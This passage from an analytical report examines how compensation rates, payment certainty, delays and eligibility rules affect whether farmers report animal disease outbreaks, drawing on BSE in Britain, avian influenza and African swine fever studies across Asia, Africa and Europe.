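The government announced full compensation on 13 February. By 8 March, the opposition MP Roland Boyes was blaming ministers for not acting sooner (Hansard, 1990). He said that notifications had risen staggeringly since the change, and that contaminated cows had entered the food chain under the old rate. John Gummer, the minister in charge, replied that cases had been rising before the announcement too. He said the disease took a long time to appear, and more cattle that had eaten contaminated feed were now falling ill. Another MP, David Clark, said farmers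 were reporting more than 460 infected cattle a week, although the government's advisory committee had expected a peak of 350 to 400.

Gummer's explanation is plausible, and the higher-than-expected figure doesn't refute it, because the committee could have underestimated the epidemic. To support Boyes's claim, the weekly count would have to jump above its existing trend soon after 13 February. Even then, publicity about BSE might have caused the jump by making farmers more alert. This case is harder to interpret than scrapie because the increase came during an epidemic that was already growing.

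Paying in full from the beginning would have been fairly cheap. A ministerial answer in Hansard (1996) put the additional cost before February 1990 at about £3.5 million. That presumably covers only the cattle that farmers reported. If a higher payment had led farmers to report more cattle, the cost would have been higher, but the government would have received more of the reports it wanted.

It is also unclear whether full payment ended concealment. According to *Farmers under-report BSE cases* (Champness, 1998), the microbiologist Stephen Dealler told the official BSE inquiry that many farmers would send cattle to slaughter at the first signs of the disease. He estimated that seven infected cows had entered the food chain for every one diagnosed, a claim he had first made in 1993, three years after the payment doubled. Mike Richards, a veterinary epidemiologist, gave the inquiry a lower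 estimate: between 1.5 and 2.5 suspect cattle eaten for every one that showed symptoms. These ratios are weak evidence of dishonesty, because they may include many animals slaughtered before anyone could have known they were ill.

Kuchler and Hamm cite a 1998 news report in which the microbiologist Richard Lacey said that cuts in British compensation had put farmers under "enormous pressure" not to report. They also cite a Portuguese veterinary official who said that his country paid more than sick animals were worth, so farmers had no financial reason to send them to slaughter. Both claims fit the theory, but neither man gave figures to support them.

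### What farmers say they would accept

Researchers can use surveys to test compensation rates that governments have never paid. Three surveys of livestock owners used contingent valuation, which asks people what they would accept or pay for something that has no ordinary market price.

*Chinese farmers' willingness to accept compensation to practice safe disposal* (Huang, Wang and Zuo, 2017) analysed face-to-face interviews held in the summer of 2015 with 331 broiler farmers in six provinces. The researchers randomly selected towns and then farmers within them. Interviewers asked each farmer whether, if avian influenza killed many of their birds, they would dispose of the carcasses safely, for example by deep burial or incineration, without compensation. Farmers who refused then heard offers of 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of what it had cost them to raise each bird.

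The official payment at the time was 10 yuan a bird, about $1.54. From the farmers' answers, Huang and colleagues predicted that about 25 percent of farmers in southern China and 40 percent in the north would refuse safe disposal at that price. To persuade 80 percent of farmers, the government would have to pay 14.1 yuan in the south, about 51 percent of the average production cost there, and 18.9 yuan in the north, about 91 percent.

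The predicted payment needed for 90 percent of farmers to accept rises to 28 yuan in the south and 25.8 yuan in the north, both above the average cost of production. But 98 percent of farmers in the south and all of those in the north accepted when the offer equalled their full production cost. The high predictions probably reflect the shape of the curve that the researchers fitted to the data, so they are poor evidence that the government would need to pay more than full cost.

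Fifty-one percent of the farmers said they would dispose of the birds safely without payment. Some may have meant it, but it is also easy to say to an interviewer. Huang and colleagues suggest that farmers also gave this answer because the hypothetical birds were already infected. Owners of healthy flocks within the three-kilometre culling zone might find a low payment unfair and refuse it.

Among farms with 2,000 to 9,999 birds, 74 percent would accept receiving no payment, compared with 34 percent of farms with more than 50,000. Huang and colleagues think fines may partly explain this. The maximum penalty for selling diseased birds was 3,000 yuan per farm, or 1.5 yuan a bird for a flock of 2,000 and 0.06 yuan a bird for a flock of 50,000. But farm size was not a significant predictor once the researchers accounted for income and other characteristics.

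The Chinese survey was about disposal, and a farmer could bury dead birds safely without telling anyone. For *Farmers' knowledge and incentive in reporting infectious animal disease* (2018), Randrianantoandro, Kubota and Kono asked 201 pig farmers directly about reporting. They conducted the interviews in December 2013 in a district of Madagascar's Analamanga region, and 175 of the farmers had experienced African swine fever. The government paid no compensation, and the same researchers had earlier estimated that about 70 percent of farmers sold infected pigs.

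All but one of the 201 farmers said they would report the disease if the government paid them. Each farmer then heard one randomly chosen offer, between 40 and 90 percent of the farm-gate price of uninfected meat. The lowest payment farmers would accept averaged 59 percent of that price, so a government that paid 59 percent would still offer many farmers less than they would accept. All the farmers offered 90 percent accepted, but there were only 11 of them.

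In a preliminary survey, 20 farmers said they would charge between 53 and 94 percent of the price of uninfected meat for contaminated meat. Compensation of 59 percent would therefore be less than some farmers thought they could get by selling. When farmers heard a compensation figure, they had already answered that they would report the disease, so someone who rejected 50 percent may have been bargaining rather than threatening to hide it.

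The Malagasy survey also found that accurate information can raise the compensation farmers want for reporting. Farmers who knew that swine fever doesn't infect people wanted about 63 percent of the farm-gate price, while those who mistakenly thought it did would accept about 49 percent. Randrianantoandro and colleagues recommend telling farmers the truth while explaining how much income they could lose if the disease keeps returning.

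In Indonesia, the payment owners said they would accept for a bird depended on whether it looked sick. *A Contingent Valuation Study on Indonesian Farmers' Willingness to Accept Compensation* (Yakhshilikov, Birol and colleagues, 2009) used a 2007 World Bank survey of poultry keepers in Yogyakarta. Interviewers asked what payment they would accept for a healthy bird, a healthy-looking bird that might have been exposed to avian influenza, and a sick bird. For a female village chicken, the average answers were about 30,000, 28,500 and 15,000 rupiah, respectively.

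Owners expected half the full amount for a sick bird but almost all of it for one that had only been exposed. This supports paying less for visibly sick birds, but also suggests that owners will resist low payments when officials cull healthy-looking flocks around an outbreak. The survey had no question about whether owners would report disease, so it cannot show that paying half for sick birds would be enough to get owners to report them.

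The percentages in these surveys are not directly comparable, because each uses a different base. For example, the Chinese payment of 10 yuan was 48 percent of the cost of producing a northern broiler, 36 percent for a southern one, and about 27 percent of the average retail price.

### Why the World Bank recommends 75 to 90 percent

The World Bank's 2006 guidance on avian influenza recommends paying between 75 and 90 percent of the farm-gate price before the outbreak, and never less than 50 or more than 100 percent. The World Bank based the range on experience and judgement rather than an estimate of how reporting changes with the rate. The upper limit is meant to stop people from bringing in birds from elsewhere to claim the payment. According to the guidance, people had done this with both healthy and possibly infected birds.

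The recommended rate therefore depends on how well the government controls poultry movement. The team suggests 90 percent where control is firm, and 75 percent where it is poor or the country has had repeated outbreaks. For a country's first outbreak, when a fast response might stop the disease from becoming established, the team suggests up to 100 percent. Thailand similarly paid full value during the first wave in 2004 and 75 percent during the second.

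Even a sensible compensation percentage is hard to apply when market prices change. In Cambodia, the price of broilers fell from $1.04 to $0.39 during an outbreak and then rose to $1.30. Compensation at 75 percent of the original price would have been $0.78, twice the market price during the outbreak but only 60 percent of the later price. That payment could attract birds from outside the culling zone during the outbreak, yet be too small for an honest farmer to replace the flock afterwards. The World Bank team recommends fixing the percentage in advance and updating the reference price every four to six months.

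Flat payments are another problem because they are generous for cheap animals and inadequate for valuable ones. In one Southeast Asian country that paid about 15 percent of market value, farmers handed over young birds and those in poor condition, but sold their best birds at market even though those birds were diseased. A government that looked only at the number of birds culled might have thought the farmers were cooperating.

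Nigeria began with a flat rate for poultry, as China later did for pigs. In the World Bank's *GDLN Third Seminar Series on Avian and Human Influenza, Compensation Policies* (2016), which summarises talks from 2007, a Nigerian official warned that some owners found the rate unattractive and might conceal the disease. Governments can set separate rates by type and age, but this takes more administration. Where that is too difficult, the World Bank team suggests weighing the whole flock and paying by the kilogram.

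The team favours paying less for sick animals than for healthy ones, and even less for dead birds, as Belgium and the Netherlands do. One North African country instead paid 60 percent more for birds that had died than for suspect birds culled nearby. But the team advises paying something for dead birds in poor countries, where people often sell them and responders may arrive too late to find any birds alive.

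Culls have not always failed when compensation was low. Indonesia initially paid around $1 for birds with a market price of $2, and sometimes promised less. The World Bank team reports that culling still reached a reasonable level, especially where officials strictly enforced movement controls. This is evidence of how farmers cooperate once officials have arrived, and getting them to report disease may require a higher payment. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, says in a compensation paper for Latin America and the Caribbean that encouraging notification requires high payments, equal to or even above the animals' full value. It warns that payments this high can also greatly weaken biosecurity.

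## Whether and when the money arrives

Farmers can wait a long time for compensation even when the rate is generous. Complaints about slow payment often mix three problems. A farmer may doubt that any money will come, may expect it but have to wait, or may find it hard to claim. In the formula for the reporting decision, doubt lowers p, waiting lowers d, and paperwork adds to C, the losses that compensation doesn't cover. The remedies also differ, since simpler forms won't speed up payment if a province's reserve fund is empty.

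In real outbreaks the three usually occur together. For example, a farmer whose neighbour has waited a year for payment may conclude that nobody will ever pay. To separate them, Pham, Peyre and colleagues surveyed 196 pig producers in two provinces of Vietnam's Red River Delta between March and July 2015 (*Application of discrete choice experiment to assess farmers' willingness to report*, 2017).

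### What 196 pig farmers chose

The researchers first held 18 focus groups with farmers and interviewed local informants to find out what influenced reporting. They then chose six features of the government's response and gave each two or three levels.

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Chance of payment | Uncertain (50 percent) or certain |
| Compensation rate | 50, 70 or 80 percent of market price |
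| Pigs culled | Only those that don't recover, or all pigs on the farm |
| Procedures for reporting and claiming | Simple or complicated |
| Pig movements in the outbreak area | Allowed or banned |
| Wait for payment | 3 months, 6 months or 1 year |

Each farmer then made 12 choices. In one, the farmer imagined that more than 40 percent of the herd showed signs of one of three notifiable diseases and had not responded to three to five days of treatment. Under option A, the government would certainly pay 50 percent of market price within three months and cull only the pigs that didn't recover. The procedures would be simple, but nobody could move pigs. Option B offered a 50 percent chance of receiving 70 percent of market price after six months. Officials would cull every pig and the paperwork would be complicated, but there would be no movement ban. The farmer could also choose not to report.

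No farmer had to say directly which feature mattered most. The researchers inferred this from the choices, using a model that gives each feature a score, adds the scores to get a total V, and converts it into a probability of reporting:

probability of reporting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−V)

Certainty of payment had the highest score, 3.33, followed by limiting the cull to pigs that didn't recover, at 2.21. A movement ban lowered the total by 0.58. Compared with a three-month wait for payment, a six-month wait lowered it by 0.44 and a one-year wait by 0.80. Raising the compensation rate from 50 to 80 percent of market price added about 0.9, so the rate and the delay mattered about equally over the ranges tested. All these effects were statistically significant, but the difference between simple and complicated procedures was not.

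Pham and colleagues used the scores to predict how many farmers would report under the rules of the time, which they took to be an uncertain payment of 70 percent after six months, complicated procedures and a movement ban. The first and last rows below are their predictions. The rows between are calculated from their published scores and change one feature at a time.

| Change to the rules | Reporting if all pigs are culled | Reporting if only unrecovered pigs are culled |
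|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 26% |
| Rate rises to 80 percent | about 5% | about 32% |
| Wait falls to three months | about 6% | about 35% |
| No movement ban | about 7% | about 39% |
| Payment becomes certain | 52% | 91% |

The paper's abstract is misleading about the last row. According to the abstract, certainty increases reporting "by up to 50% and 90%", but reporting can't rise by 90 percentage points from 26 percent. According to the results section, it rises to 52 and 91 percent.

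With the limited cull, the model predicts that 84 percent of farmers would report disease for a guaranteed payment of half the market price, compared with 26 percent for an uncertain payment of 70 percent. A government with a fixed budget might therefore get more reports by promising a lower payment and always making it.

### Why killing healthy pigs deters reports

The survey covered porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS), foot-and-mouth disease and classical swine fever. The model predicts that about half of farmers would not report disease if reporting meant losing every pig, even if compensation were certain. In interviews after the experiment, farmers explained that they were used to managing notifiable diseases such as PRRS and foot-and-mouth disease, which were constantly present in Vietnam. They also thought that treatment worked about half the time and that a recovered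 pig would earn them more than compensation would.

Suppose a farm has 100 pigs worth $100 each, and 40 of them are sick. If half the sick pigs recover and no others fall ill, a farmer who doesn't report the disease ends up with 80 pigs worth $8,000. A farmer who reports it and loses the whole herd, with compensation at 80 percent of market price, also ends up with $8,000, but has empty sheds. If officials cull only the 20 pigs that wouldn't recover, the farmer who reports ends up with pigs and compensation worth $9,600. So a full cull can make reporting a bad deal even when the government always pays immediately. Farmers also expected pig prices to rise after an outbreak, which would make the surviving pigs worth more.

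The problem was worse for sows because Vietnam paid the same amount per kilogram for every type of pig, although a sow that produces large, healthy litters is worth far more than her weight in pork. Most farmers believed that PRRS did not harm a sow's breeding performance, and they would not accept the culling of a sow without symptoms even after a test had confirmed infection. They also regarded killing healthy pigs as a waste of food. A higher payment could cover a sow's full value, but it might not satisfy a farmer who objects to the killing itself.

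Vietnamese rules allowed officials to cull the whole herd when an outbreak was new to an area or affected only a few households, and to cull only unrecovered pigs once the disease had spread widely or kept returning. The first farmer to report therefore faced the largest loss, even though that report was the most useful for stopping the disease. Farmers also couldn't be sure which rule would apply, because officials had discretion.

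Pham and colleagues recommend limited culling wherever possible, though they accept that it would probably do little to control these diseases directly. They argue that full culling wasn't controlling them either, because so few farmers reported, and that with limited culling the authorities would at least learn where the disease was. This argument is reasonable for an endemic disease but weaker for a new one, because the pigs left alive may be incubating the virus.

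Vietnam later made a similar change for African swine fever, which arrived in 2019. The review *Epidemiology and Control of African Swine Fever in Vietnam* describes how the country first culled whole farms, then moved to selective culling under its national plan for 2020–2025. It attributes a reduction in outbreaks to selective culling, better biosecurity and vaccine development together. This doesn't show whether farmers became more willing to report, and a fall in recorded outbreaks could even result from less reporting.

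A full cull also costs more, which can make payment less certain. *Local ASF challenges*, about African swine fever in the Philippines, puts the 2020 cost of stamping out at $32 million, or about $1,772 per outbreak. A government that can't afford this may have to choose between killing fewer pigs and leaving some owners unpaid.

### How far to trust the predictions

The farmers in the experiment had nothing at stake. Pham and colleagues cite research in health and environmental economics in which hypothetical choices matched real ones, but they knew of no such comparison in animal disease surveillance. One would be difficult to make because farmers who don't report are hard to find. The 4 percent figure is a prediction from the model, not a count of real reports.

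The preference for certainty also looks too strong to take literally. Dividing its score by the score for money implies that farmers would give up more than 50,000 dong per kilogram to make payment certain, although a healthy pig was worth only 48,000 per kilogram. At the 70 percent rate, the payment was 33,600 dong, so a farmer indifferent to risk should value going from a 50 percent chance of payment to certainty at 16,800. Even a farmer who took "uncertain" to mean "never" should value the change at no more than 33,600. Some farmers may have picked the certain option without considering the scheme's other features, or taken certainty as a sign that the whole scheme would be better run. The experiment is good evidence that certainty mattered more than the rate, but it doesn't reliably measure how much more.

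Its predictions are also imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 17 to 85 percent for the 52 percent figure and 6 to 65 percent for the 26 percent figure. Certainty mattered much more in one province (a score of 4.70) than in the other (2.56).

Commune vets supplied the lists of farmers and, with village heads, helped invite them. Of the 240 producers approached, 27 were unavailable or unwilling, and another 17 refused to continue once they heard the scenario. Farmers who avoid officials may therefore be underrepresented. Those who took part may also have wanted to please the vets, although a prediction of 4 percent doesn't suggest that many did.

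Officials can influence farmers' answers by sitting in on interviews. For *The Perceived Value of Passive Animal Health Surveillance* (2015), Delabouglise, Antoine-Moussiaux and colleagues interviewed 80 Vietnamese poultry farmers about avian influenza. In Hai Duong province, 24 of 40 farmers doubted that the authorities would act on a report. In Long An, where government vets attended seven of the 17 interviews with farmers, only two farmers raised such doubts.

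The results may not apply to deadlier diseases. When African swine fever is killing most of a herd, waiting for pigs to recover is rarely a realistic option, so the threat of a full cull should matter less and the emergency sale price should matter more. In the scenario, the farmer also reports late, when more than 40 percent of the herd is sick and treatment has failed. A farmer with one feverish pig has more healthy animals to lose and better reason to hope that nothing is wrong, so even the predictions for when payment is certain may overstate how likely farmers are to report early.

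### Paid in a week or in a year

The experiment suggests that farmers dislike waiting more than ordinary interest rates would imply. They would give up about 6,800 dong per kilogram to be paid after three months instead of six. That is a fifth of a payment at the 70 percent rate, or roughly 7 percent a month, compared with 3 percent in the earlier worked example. The shortest wait tested was three months, so the results can't show what would happen if the government paid within days.

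Farmers in debt may be unable to wait for compensation, however certain it is. The poultry farmers interviewed by Delabouglise and colleagues said that compensation took from several months to more than a year. Many had bought feed on credit and usually had to repay it within one production cycle of two to four months. Feed sellers confirmed that farmers who paid late faced higher interest or threats from creditors. Meanwhile, farmers in Hai Duong said they could sell sick chickens weighing over a kilogram for between a third and five-sixths of the market price. The interviews recorded farmers' accounts of their decisions, not whether they reported particular outbreaks.

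When African swine fever arrived in 2019, farmers within the same region waited very different lengths of time for compensation. *An Assessment of the Economic Impacts of the 2019 African Swine Fever* (Nguyen-Thi, Pham-Thi-Ngoc and colleagues, 2021) reports that Hanoi paid from its own reserve fund. Payment took an average of five to seven days early in the epidemic and about half a month at its peak. By the end of July, the city had paid almost 70 percent of affected households.

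Neighbouring Hung Yen province had a reserve fund of only $4.34 million against estimated losses of $20.4 million. The province was supposed to cover half the cost but had to rely on the central government, which sent $7.83 million in July. In the commune the researchers visited in June, neither officials nor farmers knew when the money would come, and it might arrive in instalments over months or years. Two farmers admitted that they would try to sell suspect pigs before anyone confirmed the disease, because they preferred a much lower price now to waiting several years for compensation.

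The case study by Nguyen-Thi and colleagues is the closest available evidence of a link between payment speed and behaviour, but it is weak. They write that many farmers sold suspect pigs instead of reporting them, but the study included at most eight farmers, chosen with the local authority's help. They didn't count reports in Hung Yen or compare them with reports in Hanoi. Farmers also had other reasons to sell. Lee, Thakur and colleagues (2020) write in *A stochastic simulation model of African swine fever transmission* that some sold pigs illegally, especially around the Tet holiday in February, because they wrongly thought the virus could infect people.

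Such sales seem to have continued. *Implementation of African Swine Fever Biosecurity and Post-Outbreak Recovery* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on visits to 24 pig farms in Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines between August 2025 and February 2026. A Vietnamese respondent described selling suspect pigs cheaply, and others described reporting late or not at all. The researchers couldn't verify whether farmers had received compensation, so these accounts don't show that slow payment was the cause.

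### Paperwork for farmers and for officials

Paperwork had no detectable effect in the Vietnamese experiment, but it did matter in a survey of 109 English pig farmers, *English Pig Farmers' Knowledge and Behaviour towards African Swine Fever Suspicion* (Guinat, Wall and colleagues, 2016). About two-thirds said they would report suspected swine fever quickly, even if it might be a false alarm. Farmers who thought reporting took little time and administrative work had five times the odds of saying so. For example, if half of the farmers who found reporting burdensome said they would report quickly, about 83 percent of the others would say the same.

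The two findings may be compatible. A Vietnamese farmer who might lose every pig and never receive any money has little reason to care about the length of the form, while an English farmer may worry less about that risk. The English result is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 33.3 for the odds ratio. It measures what farmers intend to do rather than what they do, and some may blame paperwork because it is a socially acceptable reason for not reporting.

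Some farmers in Hai Duong complained of cumbersome procedures, and others in the same study said that reporting a case or obtaining compensation could involve extra fees. Six farmers valued the trouble of reporting at a median of $694, but this included waiting and fees as well as forms. Five others who gave usable answers didn't mention such costs.

Paperwork that farmers don't see can also delay payment. In March 2019 Vietnam began paying 80 percent of the local market price for most pigs, which required officials to establish the price on a particular day. Hanoi used a price that a large pig company announced each morning. Hung Yen used the same company's prices but changed its rate only when they moved by more than 20 percent. Officials told Nguyen-Thi and colleagues that provincial finance departments wanted a detailed justification of the price, date and time behind each rate. In June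 the government switched to fixed amounts based on production costs, because central and provincial budgets couldn't cover what it had promised in March. Fixed amounts are easier to administer, but changing the terms partway through an epidemic gives farmers another reason to doubt future promises of compensation.

### When farmers don't expect to be paid

Farmers can go on doubting that they will be paid even after the compensation system changes. *Understanding Smallholder Pigkeepers' Awareness and Perceptions of African Swine Fever* (Moskalenko, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) reports on focus groups held with 52 Ukrainian smallholders in 2021. Participants said that if they heard officials were setting up a restricted zone, they would probably slaughter their pigs and can the meat before anyone came to cull the animals. They didn't expect fair compensation, and many suspected that the authorities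 would try to avoid paying. Ukraine had by then moved responsibility for compensation from local reserve funds to the state budget, and the researchers think the distrust probably came from the older system.

The smallholders insisted they would never slaughter a sick pig, though one group thought neighbours might. None had experienced a confirmed outbreak, so the study recorded their opinions about a cull triggered by someone else's report and didn't measure whether they would report disease in their own pigs. The smallholders accepted culling on infected farms more readily than culling every pig in the surrounding zone, which some considered pointless if the animals were healthy.

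In South Africa, farmers who doubted they would be compensated seem to have been right. One veterinary official quoted in *A knowledge, attitude and practices assessment of control measures for bovine tuberculosis* said that compensation had no standard procedure and that officials were not allowed to discuss it with farmers. Twelve of the 15 officials surveyed disagreed that compensation for cattle with tuberculosis was adequate. An information campaign can't solve this problem, because farmers already understand the situation.

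Yet almost all of the 61 South African farmers agreed that owners should report every abortion, a common sign of brucellosis in cattle. This was their opinion rather than what they did, but it shows that people can distrust the government's promises and still approve of reporting. One official thought that farmers failed to report tuberculosis and brucellosis mainly because infected cattle often looked healthy.

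Philippine studies often name compensation as a reason farmers don't report disease, but they offer little direct evidence. *Factors Affecting the Spread, Diagnosis, and Control of African Swine Fever* lists inadequate compensation and distrust of government support among the reasons for resistance to reporting. This is the researchers' assessment of the national control programme, not a measurement of farmers' behaviour. *Beyond Numbers* (Cooper, Smith and colleagues, 2022) includes a farmer who, much like the Vietnamese poultry farmers, was struggling to repay informal credit for feed. According to Moskalenko and colleagues, the same study describes people hiding pigs from a cull because they feared compensation would be too low.

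The survey in Abuyog, Leyte, came closer to measuring reporting because it asked 392 farmers, butchers, meat sellers and local officials about their own practices. Among those who had seen suspected swine fever and not reported it, 36 percent said they wanted to avoid conflict with neighbours. The rest gave no specific reason. *Understanding the knowledge, attitudes, and practices of stakeholders* links this conflict to the culling of uninfected pigs on nearby farms. If so, even a farmer whose own herd is certain to die can be deterred from reporting, because neighbours' healthy pigs may be culled as a result. Prompt and certain payment to those neighbours might then matter as much as payment to the farmer who reports.

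### The missing comparison

No known study links the dates on which farmers received compensation to how quickly they or their neighbours reported later outbreaks. Comparing Hanoi with Hung Yen would raise the same problem as comparing countries, because Hanoi may also have better veterinary services. A more informative study would compare communes within one province, some of which had been paid when the next outbreak began while others were still waiting. Payment records would supply the dates, and the share of each herd already infected when vets arrived would roughly indicate how long the farmer had waited to call them.

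## Who is left out of compensation: traders and small keepers in avian influenza programmes

Avian influenza programmes usually compensate only the owners of birds that officials have culled. The World Bank team, which included staff from FAO and the International Food Policy Research Institute, looked for governments that had paid anyone else in the poultry trade and found one case. When Hong Kong carried out a mass cull and suspended live-bird trading in May 2001, its government gave financial help to everyone employed in the live markets. The team thought few countries could copy this, because Hong Kong had plenty of money and few people to pay, all in one place.

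### Traders

A trader may legally own the birds caged at a market, but compensation schemes are designed around farms. The World Bank team lists birds culled at a market as a case where officials have to work out who owns them.

Suppose a trader has paid $200 for 100 chickens and notices that some are ill. Selling them quickly would still bring in $100. Reporting them would bring no compensation and would cost the trader $50 of business while the market was closed. If the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, the earlier formula, with the payment T set to zero, shows that the fine would have to reach $1,400, seven times the price of the birds, before reporting became the better choice. The government can encourage a farmer to report by making compensation larger or more reliable, but with the trader it can only use penalties.

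Traders also compete with the government for farmers' birds. Suppose a chicken is normally worth $2 at the farm gate and $2.50 in the city, and transport costs 30 cents. A government that compensates farmers at 75 percent of the farm-gate price offers $1.50, perhaps paid six weeks later. A trader can offer $1.60 in cash today and still make 60 cents on each bird that looks healthy enough to sell.

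The gap was probably wider in Vietnam. In 2004 the government paid only 10 to 15 percent of market value, well below what farmers in Hai Duong later said they could get for sick chickens.

Paying traders might not solve the problem. If they could claim $1.50 for every sick bird, they could safely offer farmers almost that much for a suspect flock, take it to market, and claim compensation if it fell ill. They would have more reason to report disease, but also to buy and move infected birds. A payment below the usual purchase price would reduce this risk, though not for birds bought at a steep discount. The World Bank team suggested that some form of compensation might help where traders were clearly spreading infection, but left the question to a more detailed study. The team did not say whether the Hong Kong payments changed what traders reported.

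### Growers, workers and backyard keepers

In contract farming, a company called an integrator usually supplies the capital and owns the birds, while a grower provides the land, sheds and labour. The grower sees the birds every day, but the compensation goes to the integrator. In countries where courts reliably enforce contracts, governments tend to pay the integrator and encourage it to pass on a share. The World Bank team warned that growers in developing countries might receive nothing.

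It proposed dividing the payment according to how many days the grower had worked. For example, a grower who would have earned $2,100 for a 42-day cycle would get $1,500 if the cull came on day 30, and the integrator would get the rest. The government would pay no more than it would for an independent farmer's birds. One drawback is that the grower would earn another $50 for each day they waited to report, though few growers could wait long with a disease this deadly. Growers may also have less chance to hide disease than independent farmers. In Brazil and Thailand, where large commercial farms keep 70 to 80 percent of the birds, company vets monitor many growers.

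Hired workers may notice the first dead birds, but they too have no claim to compensation and could lose their wages while the sheds stand empty. This probably discourages reporting, but a worker has less to lose than an owner who is hiding disease, and may simply tell the boss.

Backyard keepers are often eligible for compensation but don't receive it. Most have no records, and governments rarely register them. Backyard flocks held about a third of all birds in Indonesia and Vietnam when the World Bank team wrote its report. The owner is often a woman, so a payment to the head of the household may go to her husband. Several countries have banned small urban flocks. These bans tend to make keepers hide their birds, and a keeper who reports disease in an illegal flock has to admit to owning it. The team's fieldwork suggested that more than one in ten Egyptian poultry producers kept small flocks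 in cities.

Gaps in compensation coverage are hard to fix after an outbreak starts. In at least two low-income countries, officials who went from village to village registering poultry keepers reportedly helped spread the disease.

Owners can also lose their claim if their birds die before the cull, because most schemes pay nothing for dead birds. Suppose a keeper has ten sick chickens. The government pays $1.50 for each live bird, and a neighbour would buy all ten today for $10. The keeper makes more money by reporting only if at least seven are still alive when the culling team arrives. The disease kills so quickly that a keeper in a remote village could report at once and still get nothing.

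Nigeria tried to solve this by basing eligibility on the date of the report. Owners could claim for birds that had died if they could prove that they had told a local authority while the birds were alive. They also needed a signed culling record or a certificate from the village's traditional ruler or civil authority. This rewards prompt reporting even when the official response is slow, but it disadvantages keepers whose whole flock dies before they notice a problem.

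Farmers whose birds survive but can't be sold because of a movement ban usually get no compensation. Egypt was an exception on paper, offering farmers in surrounding areas $0.50 a bird for lost access to markets. Vietnam later began paying about two-thirds of the normal rate for birds that officials culled because their owners could no longer care for them.

### Five programmes

The World Bank team describes the schemes that Vietnam, Indonesia, Egypt and Nigeria ran in the early years of the H5N1 epidemic. Cambodia had no general policy of paying for culled birds. It briefly tried paying cash in 2004, according to The Cambodia Daily's *Villagers Hiding Poultry From Bird Flu Inspectors*, and later offered to replace sick birds with healthy ones.

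| Country | Payment per bird | Who qualified | Who delivered the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam (2004) | 5,000 dong ($0.32); provinces could add more | Households, farms and cooperatives; state-owned companies had a separate scheme | Central and provincial governments, based on local counts |
| Indonesia | About $1, roughly half the market price | Small commercial and backyard keepers, but not large producers | Government vets, in cash at the cull |
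| Egypt | $0.87 for a chicken over 30 days old | Large commercial farms | A branch of the state agricultural bank |
| Nigeria (2006) | 250 naira ($1.90), whatever the type or age | Poultry owners, but small ones reportedly went unpaid | Community associations, after a local government committee approved the claim |
| Cambodia | No regular payment | Nobody | Nobody |

The best evidence that exclusion reduces reporting comes from a North African country that the World Bank team doesn't name. The government first promised to compensate everyone, then limited compensation to licensed farms, then to larger ones, and finally ended it. Small keepers' reports peaked early on, then "dried up completely" after the government suspended their payments. The country was probably Egypt, which the team visited and which paid only large farms.

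The account gives no dates and no count of reports. Reports fall when an outbreak ends, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because the team says the main source of the virus remained unchecked. Farmers may also have been reacting to the broken promise. A country that had never offered to pay small keepers might have received few reports from them anyway, but it wouldn't have given them this reason to distrust the government.

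Indonesia excluded large producers instead. The team said that paying small keepers on the spot was reportedly encouraging them to report disease, but gave no figures. Together with the North African case, this suggests that governments with limited money should pay small keepers first. Large farms are more likely to have their own vets, bank credit and a stake in exports. In the longer term, the team recommended public compensation for small keepers, with levies and insurance covering large commercial farms.

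The team reports that small owners in Nigeria went unpaid but doesn't say whether these owners reported fewer outbreaks. In Vietnam, the law covered households, but a quarter of the poorest provinces couldn't afford to add to the central payment. A layer hen was worth about 100,000 dong, so an owner who received only the basic 5,000 got a twentieth of the bird's value, which is hardly better than being ineligible.

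The same applies to owners of unusually valuable birds when payment is based on the price of an ordinary chicken. The World Bank team says this kind of exclusion is likely to lead to noncompliance, and became a problem with fighting cocks in Thailand, pet songbirds in Vietnam and village chickens in Indonesia.

### What Cambodian owners did

McPake, Gilbert and colleagues (2022) interviewed 44 officials and poultry owners in Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam in 2019 for *Role of regulatory capacity in the animal and human health systems*. Cambodian owners and village chiefs worried about losing their own and their neighbours' birds. Some owners had borrowed money to raise poultry and didn't know how they would repay it after a cull. They avoided culls by not reporting disease, hiding their birds, moving them elsewhere or selling them at market.

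Officials described the same behaviour. The head of animal health in Prey Kabbas district told The Cambodia Daily that farmers often hid cases because the authorities would destroy their poultry. He said that Cambodia was too poor to pay for culled birds. The Cambodia Daily's *For Poor, Eating Dead Poultry Is a Calculated Risk* similarly reports that subsistence farmers often rushed sick and dying birds to market. In Kampot province, farmers said the government would have to pay if it wanted them to cooperate with culls, according to Sam (2006), in *Where's the money?*

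This is good evidence that some owners hid or sold birds and that the lack of compensation was one reason. It doesn't show how many would have reported if Cambodia had paid. McPake and colleagues interviewed only five Cambodian owners and three Vietnamese ones, and didn't compare the number of reports in the two countries. One Cambodian owner had never heard of H5N1. In some seasons almost every chicken in the village died, and the villagers regarded it as normal and told nobody. Compensation wouldn't help much until these owners knew there was something to report. Others couldn't reach the village animal health worker or didn't know whom to call.

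The offer of replacement birds had a similar problem, because villagers didn't know about it. Even those who did might have preferred cash, since lenders are unlikely to accept young chickens as repayment.

### Four percent in Nepal

A survey in Nepal appears to show that almost nobody reported sick birds. In April 2009, a few months after the country's first outbreak, Neupane, Khanal and colleagues interviewed 96 people on 30 farms in Rupandehi district (*Knowledge, attitudes and practices related to avian influenza among poultry workers*, 2012). About 63 percent owned their farms and the rest were employees. When asked what they usually did when they found sick or dead poultry, only 4 percent said they told the district livestock office about dead birds, and 1 percent about sick ones. Almost all said they treated sick birds and buried dead ones.

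Rupandehi had no known cases of H5N1, and the question was about ordinary sickness and death, so these low figures don't necessarily mean that farmers were hiding an epidemic. They do suggest that an early case of avian influenza could have gone unreported, because the first birds affected might have looked like ordinary losses.

Ineligibility can't explain the result either. The researchers chose farms from an official register of those with more than 50 chickens, so most of the owners were probably easier to identify and pay than backyard keepers. All 96 people agreed that the government should cull poultry on infected farms or in infected areas, but only 42 percent thought its compensation plans were adequate. Neupane and colleagues suggest that stigma, not knowing how to report and fear of uncompensated losses may discourage reporting. They didn't test whether people who considered the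 compensation inadequate were less likely to notify the authorities, and with only four or five people reporting, the survey was too small to tell.

### The case for narrow eligibility

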